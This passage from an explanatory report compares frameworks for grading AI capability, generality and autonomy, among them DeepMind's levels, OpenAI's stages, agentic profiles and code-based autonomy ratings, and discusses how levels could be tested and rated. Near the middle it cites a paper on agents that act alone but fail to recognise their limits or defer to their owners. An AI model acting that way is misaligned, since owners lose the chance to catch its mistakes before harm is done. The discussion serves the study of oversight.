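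| Clinical gradient | Action within a clinical task | Authority to act without approval of each case | Hospital | AI manages care and adapts what it does | Hospitals, if they adopt it |
| DeepMind mathematics scale | Finished result | AI's contribution and the result's significance | Researchers who publish the result | AI alone produced a landmark breakthrough | The researchers who work with Aletheia |
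| Zeltser's matrix | Class of action in one workflow | How closely a person controls the action | The team responsible for the workflow | AI acts and a person audits afterward | Company security teams |

The highest level means different things on different scales. Claude Code earns the maximum of three stars even in Manual mode, but no current system has reached the top of DeepMind's general performance column. A vendor could truthfully call its agent "top-level" on the star scale, and a buyer might take that as a claim about DeepMind's scale.

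### The same names for different levels

Level names can mislead even a reader who knows which number goes with which name, and "consultant" is the worst case. It refers to the AI at DeepMind's autonomy Level 2, where the AI helps when a person calls on it, but to the user at L3 on the user-role scale, where the agent plans and does most of the work and the user gives input when asked. If a manager approves an agent "at the consultant level", one colleague might expect software that answers questions while another expects software that runs the project.

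"Collaborator" is less confusing because both the AI and the user collaborate. It is Level 3 on DeepMind's table, where it describes the AI, and L2 on the user-role scale, where it describes the user. The two levels involve similar ways of working, but "consultant" is one level below "collaborator" on DeepMind's table and one level above it on the user-role scale.

"Agent" is the name of DeepMind's highest autonomy level and of OpenAI's middle stage. In Manual mode, Claude Code is an agent on OpenAI's scale but three levels below "AI as an Agent" on DeepMind's. Lassiter and Bent point out that people also use the word for software that only calls tools, software that independently pursues a goal in several steps, and software that adapts over time. A contract that permits "agents" should therefore specify which actions the software may take without approval.

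Product names add to the confusion. OpenAI sold an agent called Operator, which Feng and colleagues placed at L2, where the user is a collaborator. In a footnote, they warn readers not to confuse it with their L1, where the user is the operator. A safer label gives the scale, the level number and who holds the role, such as "user-role scale, L3, with the user as consultant".

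## How capability, generality and autonomy get mixed together

A label such as "user-role scale, L3" identifies the scale but doesn't show whether the scale measures only one thing. A scale mixes capability, generality and autonomy if a system must change in more than one of them to move up a level. Readers can also mix them up by treating a level of one as a level of another, for example by assuming that a highly capable model can work unsupervised.

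Zheng and colleagues argue that people discussing autonomy often confuse what a system can do with what it should be allowed to do. They point out that organizations routinely separate the two for human staff. An accountant, for example, may be able to pay a supplier but still need a manager's signature.

### Systems that have one property without the others

AlphaFold has very high capability but little generality or autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate it as superhuman because it predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists. It performs only this task, and it runs only when a scientist gives it a sequence.

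A script that copies an office's files to a backup drive every night could run for years without anyone's attention, but it can't do anything else and would fail if someone renamed the drive. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which ranks systems from fixed automation to full AGI, puts this kind of software at its lowest level, which requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 out of 1 on scripted workflows. The next level, for agents built on language models, requires a lower autonomy score, 0.5 on bounded tasks, but these agents must also use at least three tools and cope with mild changes in conditions. A separate list of thresholds in the paper raises autonomy from 0.6 to 1 and generality from 0.3 to 1 over the same four steps. This conflates the two, because a system that became more autonomous but no more general would apparently stay at the same level.

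Generality doesn't guarantee capability either. The chatbots of 2023 could attempt almost any written task, but they did most of them only as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A model that is both general and capable can still have little autonomy, as Claude Code does in Manual mode.

Researchers can also vary autonomy by itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied an AI system's autonomy across scenarios but kept its generality, its effect on the world and the complexity of its goals the same, so the paper uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. This is harmless within the study, but readers should not apply its results about "more agentic" AI to more capable AI.

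### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to keep these properties apart. It gives an agent four separate levels instead of one.

*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. It depends on how much the agent can change and on whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent affects the outside world only through people). An AI financial adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that carries them out. *Goal complexity* is lowest for goals like turning off a light and much higher for goals like choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. *Generality* is the range of roles, contexts and tasks in which the agent works effectively.

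| Level | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal (whoever directs it) dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Limited effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Limited effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
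| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal has input on critical decisions | Limited physical effects, substantial effects through people, or control of a whole simulation | A complex goal, split into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or comprehensive effects through people | Many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
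| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Near-complete control of a physical environment | Goals the agent sets itself, or vague ones it interprets | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an agent's four levels its "agentic profile", and they draw profiles for four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
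| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

Waymo's car is the most autonomous of the four systems and ChatGPT-3.5 is the least, but ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than the car. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are equally autonomous, but their mistakes can have different effects. AlphaGo picks its moves alone, though people start the games and deal with technical problems, and the worst result of a mistake is a lost game of Go. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer and send requests to other software, so its mistakes can affect people who never used it.

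Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to DeepMind's matrix having only two columns, "narrow" and "general", because generality comes in degrees and forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. Two of their examples, AlphaGo and a self-driving car, are both "narrow" in the matrix, even though driving involves many related tasks and Go is a single game. Another, ChatGPT, is in the "general" column, but their own scale has two levels of generality above it. Their levels are still somewhat vague. An agent at G.4 must cover most domains of human cognitive work, but they don't list the domains, so an assessor would face much the same problem as with DeepMind's "most tasks".

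None of the four dimensions in their framework measures how well a system performs compared with people, so AlphaGo's profile does not show that its play is superhuman. A much weaker program might get the same four levels if it could still be said to have mastered Go.

The autonomy levels also include some generality. An agent moves from A.1 to A.2 partly by doing a range of tasks instead of one. The backup script could therefore be at A.1, because it does a single task, or at A.5, because it does its whole job without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to judge AlphaGo relative to its job, since they place it at A.3 although it plays only one game. They adapted the levels from SAE International's scale, where the ambiguity hardly matters because every task is part of driving.

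The efficacy levels have no obvious place for an agent that moves money between bank accounts. The agent isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to act on its output, and doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels as initial guidance that needs refinement, and a category for direct digital action would be a useful addition.

### OpenAI's stages and charter

OpenAI's five stages conflate capability, generality and autonomy because they don't rank systems by any one of these alone. Moving from reasoner to agent, for example, requires more reliability as well as more autonomy.

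Readers have disagreed about what the stages measure. Bloomberg described them as a way to track progress toward software that can outperform people, which is a matter of performance. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) called them five levels of AGI, which suggests generality, although no stage mentions it. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a proposal for measuring self-directed behavior, treats them as a ceiling on the complexity of tasks and points out that a stage 5 system could still be a tool. For example, software might be able to do all the work of an insurance company but act only when its owner gives an order. OpenAI's brief descriptions don't rule out any of these readings, though they can't all be right.

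The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter includes all three properties. The systems must be "highly autonomous" (autonomy) and outperform humans (capability) at most economically valuable work (generality). Suppose a company has an AI system that does most jobs better than people, but an employee must approve every action. The system isn't highly autonomous, so it isn't AGI under the charter. If the company drops the approvals, the system arguably becomes AGI, even though its capability and generality haven't changed.

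This result is reasonable for predicting effects on employment, because a system that needs constant approval still needs people, but it is poor for measuring technical progress. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to their Level 4, Exceptional AGI, which doesn't require autonomy, so they leave out one of the charter's three conditions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps AGI in OpenAI's mission but doesn't define it, so it doesn't show whether autonomy is still part of the definition.

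### DeepMind's two tables

Morris and colleagues avoid most of the problem by grading performance and autonomy in separate tables, and conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". *The Autonomous Agency Scale* criticizes the autonomy table for describing how people choose to deploy a system, not the system's own capacity to direct itself. But this helps keep autonomy separate from capability, because people can change how they deploy a model without changing the model itself.

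The top level of the autonomy table does not fully separate autonomy from capability. If a company stopped supervising a weak agent, the agent would work without human involvement but would not qualify for Level 5, which also requires an AI to know when to consult people. Reaching Level 5 therefore requires a more capable system as well as a different division of work. The "unlocking" column also encourages readers to infer one kind of level from the other, even though Morris and colleagues warn that capability does not determine autonomy.

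### Scoring the definitions of AGI

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) compares five families of AGI definitions by whether each could settle a public dispute about whether a system is AGI. It scores one example from each family as high, partial or low on five criteria, and also scores a sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable.

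| Family and example | Testable | Requires generality | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than people (a typical version written for the study) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a structured scale (DeepMind's levels) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
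| Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (the ARC-AGI tests) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No single definition | Low | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

DeepMind's levels are the only example with a high score for autonomy, because they state exactly what role it plays. A definition that required autonomy under precise conditions would also score high, since the criterion measures how clearly a definition treats autonomy, not whether it keeps autonomy separate. The charter gets "partial" because it says "highly autonomous" without a condition anyone could check. The study therefore supports a narrower criticism of the charter than the conflation argument does. It shows that the charter is vague about autonomy, but does not address whether autonomy belongs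 in a definition of AGI.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that existing AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. Whether the claim held depended on the definition. The performance definition could support it for some choices of tasks. DeepMind's levels, the ten-area test and the skill-learning test did not support it, and the economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy.

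These verdicts are out of date because they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24 percent of the private problems, while GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on a later test in the series. One person chose the definitions and gave them the scores in the table, and nobody has tested whether other people would score them the same way. The paper states this limitation and includes the scoring rules so that others can try. It gives no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements that the study was meant to show.

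### The case for a combined scale

Capability and autonomy often rise together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and at the same level on generality. They note that one improvement can affect several dimensions. Better reasoning, for example, lets an agent pursue more complex goals and get past obstacles without human guidance. Someone who infers more autonomy from more capability will often be right when comparing successive products from the same laboratory.

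Long unattended work also requires reliability, because errors accumulate. Zheng and colleagues limit each specialized agent in their data system to chains of about three or four reasoning steps because language models are less reliable over longer chains.

But this argument supports a link between autonomy and reliability at a particular job, not between autonomy and capability in general. The backup script is reliable because its job is simple. Zheng and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They write that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within tight limits, but their table restricts the least capable systems to tasks that a person explicitly starts. The table's examples of these systems include an isolated manufacturing system, which can run all day without anyone starting each task.

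A single number is also easier to use. Zheng and colleagues wanted lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, to be able to apply their scale, and they warn that people will ignore or inconsistently apply a framework that is too complicated. Four dimensions with six levels each may be too many for a busy review committee. Their solution is to use two numbers, so "C4/A3" means that a system has the fourth level of capability and permission to work at the third level of autonomy. This is almost as easy to remember as "level 4" and much less confusing.

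### Mistakes that follow from mixing them

The most dangerous mistake is to remove supervision because an agent has reached a capability milestone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. The paper puts them at level 2 of Mirsky's scale, because level 3 requires an agent to recognize its limits and hand over control before it gets into trouble. An owner impressed by how well such an agent handled email might stop checking on it and learn of a serious mistake only after the damage was done.

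Some reasons for supervision have nothing to do with the model's ability. ExxonMobil limits its oil field assistant to giving advice partly because engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but engineers would still lack that record.

A regulator could make the opposite mistake and exempt a powerful system because it has little autonomy. The owner might be able to turn off the approval requests in seconds, leaving the exempt system unsupervised. Rules based on autonomy alone would also treat AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike, because both are at A.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using each dimension for a different decision. Autonomy would determine how closely people monitor an agent, and efficacy would determine the safety measures. Goal complexity would indicate how hard it is to verify that the agent is doing what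 people want, and generality would indicate whether rules for one industry are enough.

They also recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, because new tools or many more users can change an agent's profile even when the underlying model stays the same. For instance, a hospital that approved a model for summarizing records should not rely on that approval after connecting the model to its pharmacy.

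Buyers may mistake autonomy for intelligence. A program that processes invoices "fully autonomously" may be an ordinary script that stops working when a supplier changes the layout of its bills. People can also mistake measurements of capability for measurements of autonomy. METR estimates how long a task a model can handle. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* describes these estimates as a measure of how much a system can accomplish once someone has told it to act on its own. A higher estimate means the model is more capable, but it doesn't show that anyone has given the model more independence or that anyone should.

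In contracts, this confusion can lead to financial disputes. If a contract used the charter's definition of AGI, the parties might disagree about whether a system was "highly autonomous", and one of them might control the setting that determined the answer. OpenAI and Microsoft have since made their agreement less dependent on the term AGI. Aguilera Briones reports that an April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and that the remaining payments no longer depend on technological milestones. The companies' public statements don't explain why they made the change.

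## How a level could be tested

When a payment or a legal duty depends on a level, the parties need to agree beforehand on what would show that a system has reached it. For a capability level, they need tasks, scores and a group of people to compare the system with. Test scores don't show how a system works with its user, which the parties need to know to assign an autonomy level.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

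In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for the kind of testing its Levels of AGI had left to others. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

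The plan has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should be private so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data. An outside party should audit the tasks and the results. OpenAI's measurements of its research intern had no such audit. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives ten percentiles, one for each faculty, instead of a single score.

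One of the paper's example profiles is above the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system can match at least half of the sample. The standard is stricter than this description suggests, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher, but most of the sample would probably still fail.

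The same system can also give different answers to the same question. Google DeepMind's newer benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, addresses this problem with simple everyday questions. It checks whether models answer correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model with a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 59 percent chance of succeeding in all five.

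Tools can also change what a test measures. A memory test about historical events becomes a search test if the system can look up the answers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test whole systems, with their built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and because customers use the whole system. The score depends partly on the software around the model, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

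The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for producing such profiles, so Google DeepMind held a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants built tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, current benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or repeating patterns from its training data.

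Google DeepMind promised the results for June 1. An automated news digest, *AI Model Wins $25,000 Prize in DeepMind Kaggle Competition* (2026), reported in July that an AI model had won a prize and that participants had questioned the quality of the winning entry. The digest is weak evidence, and its report may mix up the tests with the systems they were meant to test. Even excellent entries would supply only tasks, and evaluators would still have to recruit people for the comparison.

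### Which adults a system has to beat

Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high school diploma. "Levels of AGI" uses skilled adults, meaning people who have the skill in question. The two groups are nearly the same for writing a simple email in one's own language, but they can be very different for less common skills.

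Suppose a test has 40 questions about errors in statistical charts, and a system answers 24 correctly. It beats 70 percent of the representative sample but only 30 percent of adults who have learned statistics. A cognitive profile would use the first group and place the system well above the median on this test. The Levels of AGI would use the second group and rate it Emerging at this task, because it misses the 50th-percentile threshold for Competent. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it "outperforms 70 percent of adults", and a reader who knew only the Levels of AGI might conclude that it was Competent. Converting one percentile into the other requires testing both groups.

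Sample size also matters, especially at high levels. The threshold for Exceptional is the 99th percentile, which in a sample of 100 people depends on the best one or two scores. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people score above it, so the estimate is steadier. But recruiting 1,000 skilled adults for each of several hundred tasks would be very expensive. No sample could prove that a system outperforms every human, as Level 5 requires. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

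### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a third baseline, the "well-educated adult". It adapts psychological tests for people and organizes them by Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities based on more than a century of research on test results. Each of ten areas counts for 10 percent of the score, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI.

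| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

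GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 available points, which does not mean that it outperformed 57 percent of adults. The score therefore can't be translated into one of DeepMind's levels, and Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

The definition lists abilities with sample questions rather than setting a fixed test. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This helps because AI systems can quickly outgrow a fixed test. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the winning competition score rose from 24 percent to 91 percent in a year (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). But two assessors may choose different questions and arrive at different totals. The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, so they are of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

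Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could score 90 percent and still be unable to remember what a user taught it the day before, because it can't store long-term memories. The objection affects comparisons between lower scores but not the definition of AGI itself, which requires full marks in every area. For example, a successor to GPT-5 could gain ten points either by acquiring long-term memory or by perfecting its sight and hearing without acquiring any.

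Aguilera Briones points out that the ten areas come from a theory of human abilities that predates the argument over AGI, so evaluators can't quietly drop an area after seeing a favored system fail it. But the weights and the adapted tests were chosen later, for AI. The definition also doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### Numeric gates and where they come from

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory and value for money. It multiplies the weighted scores instead of adding them, so a zero on any axis with nonzero weight makes the overall index zero. The system must also pass separate thresholds, or "gates", for each level. For planning, the gates are 0.5 at level AAI-2, 0.7 at AAI-3 and 0.9 at AAI-4.

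Some of the gates describe useful experiments. To reach AAI-2, for example, a system must keep at least 80 percent of its overall score for seven days, without anyone repairing it, while evaluators change the interfaces and software it relies on. A company could run this test on an agent before letting it work unsupervised for a week.

The planning gate looks just as objective, but the result depends on two anchors that the evaluator chooses: the raw score that counts as 0 and the raw score that counts as 1. The formula is

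adjusted score = (raw score − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor).

Suppose a system's raw score is 0.8 and the upper anchor is 1. A lower anchor of 0.2 gives an adjusted score of 0.75, which passes the AAI-3 gate, but a lower anchor of 0.5 gives 0.6, which fails. The paper suggests using a well-tuned AI agent as the lower anchor and a team of experts as the upper one. Evaluators must publish both anchors and keep them fixed while comparing systems, so that they can't move one to favor a particular system. If they later replaced the lower anchor with a better agent, however, an unchanged system could drop a level.

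The thresholds are defaults that each field may tighten. The paper illustrates them with synthetic experiments and doesn't derive them from the performance of real systems. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a follow-up by the same author, bases the levels on a system's worst result in each family of tasks and analyzes no data. The meaning of the levels also changed between the two papers. AAI-0 referred to scripts that run by themselves in the first paper and to software that needs human oversight at every step in the second.

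DeepMind's 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are also conventions, though easier to understand. A threshold would be better justified if something important changed at that point. For example, if customer-service agents with planning scores below 0.7 often left jobs half finished and those above it rarely did, 0.7 would be a sensible minimum for that work. None of these papers reports such evidence. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that cognitive tests can't replace a trial of the system in its intended job.

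### Testing an agent with a user on standby

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent works through a set of tasks with a user available to help. The evaluator allows more help in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, *T*.

Suppose a company tests an agent on 50 travel expense claims and sets *T* at 90 percent, or 45 claims.

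| Round | Help the user may give | Claims handled correctly | Reaches *T*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 (62%) | No |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections, as at L4 | 41 (82%) | No |
| 3 | Advice and preferences too, as at L3 | 46 (92%) | Yes |

The user records what they did, and the evaluator compares the record from the successful round with the descriptions of the levels. This agent is at L3, but it would have been at L5 if it had passed the first round. Identifying an L1 agent takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and then adding or removing help. Starting at L3 would save one round here.

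The agent's level depends heavily on the threshold *T*, which Feng and colleagues leave to the evaluator. With the same results, the agent would be at L4 if *T* were 80 percent and at L5 if it were 60 percent. At 95 percent, it would need a fourth round with even more help. Chance also matters, since 46 successes in 50 are compatible with a long-run success rate of about 81 to 97 percent. A user who sees the same claims three times will learn which ones are difficult, so each round should use new claims of similar difficulty.

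A more basic problem is that the procedure measures how little help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, but Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of design.

Suppose the expenses agent asks an employee about unclear receipts, but makes its best guess if nobody answers within a minute. The company then installs a better model and changes nothing else. In the first round, nobody answers, but the agent now guesses well enough to handle 47 claims correctly, which puts it at L5. In everyday use, it still asks for advice and the employee can still correct it, so its design still puts it at L3.

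The test does reflect design when the software has a hard stop. An agent that can't pay any claim without approval will fail the first round no matter how good its model is. An agent designed to accept no input is at L5 by definition, but if it fails the first round, it can't be given more help, so the procedure assigns it no level.

Feng and colleagues also describe the goal as measuring how much involvement an agent requests, which is closer to their definition. Evaluators could record both the help an agent requests in normal use and the help it needs. The first would show the level at which the agent operates, and the second would show whether it is good enough to operate at that level. An autonomy certificate, which sets a maximum level, would mainly require the first measurement. A company deciding whether to buy the agent would want both.

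### Reading the agent's code

SAE International avoids the difficulty by assigning levels according to the manufacturer's intent. For an AI agent, an outsider can check some of that intent by reading the code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this by rating five attributes of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Their definition of autonomy is broader than Feng and colleagues' because it includes the agent's possible impact as well as human oversight.

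| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the host computer and the internet |
| Orchestration | Fixed interactions between agents | Flexible interactions with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
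| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Raters can find much of this in a few settings. In AutoGen, for example, the `human_input_mode` setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Inspecting settings doesn't require running the agent, so it takes few resources and can't cause an accident. Raters could also inspect large numbers of open-source agents this way. Eight of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven got it for the human in the loop.

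Feng and colleagues object that a setting can't show what happens between an agent and its user. If a model is instructed to ask before large payments, only a trial will show whether it does. Code inspection can also miss the effects of outside services and changes in behavior that appear only in use. Counting approvals isn't enough either. Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that needs approval for every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They say that whether the first is less autonomous may depend on which actions need approval.

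Applications with several agents are especially hard to rate. Two of the ten, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one agent that involved a person and others that didn't. The scoring rules put mixed settings in the middle category, but the final ratings put Dream Team in the highest category for autonomy and GraphRAG in the lowest.

### Whether raters agree

A procedure is of little use if two people who follow it carefully reach different levels. Three researchers rated the AutoGen applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

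κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Overall kappa was 0.64, which the paper calls substantial. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

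Cihon and colleagues explain that actions were hard to rate because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. The kappa for actions is probably also low partly because of how the formula corrects for chance agreement. Eight applications ended up in one category for actions and two in another. If the individual ratings were split the same way, raters would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that about 78 percent of the pairs of ratings matched. The same calculation for the human in the loop gives about 84 percent. The raters may therefore have disagreed only slightly more often about actions than about the human in the loop, even though the kappa for actions is less than half as high.

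This was a small pilot with one framework, and the raters never combined the five attributes into a single level, so a kappa of 0.64 doesn't show that independent raters would agree on whether an agent is at L3 or L4. They might not, since Feng and colleagues and the AI Agent Index already differ on deep research products. Capability scales have a similar gap. Hendrycks and colleagues invite anyone to assess a system by hand, but their paper gives only one set of scores for each model.

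Lassiter and Bent found no standard collection of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, and have started one called the Agent Compendium. Shared methods would make it easier to test whether raters agree on an agent's level. Researchers could give five outsiders the code, settings and activity logs of 30 agents and ask each person to assign user-role levels independently. They should use a weighted measure of agreement, because ordinary Fleiss' kappa gives the same weight to a disagreement between L3 and L4 as to one between L1 and L5.

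High agreement would not prove the levels were right, since all five people might trust the same misleading setting. But if they often disagreed by two levels or more, a contract that required "L3 or below" without further detail would probably lead to a dispute.
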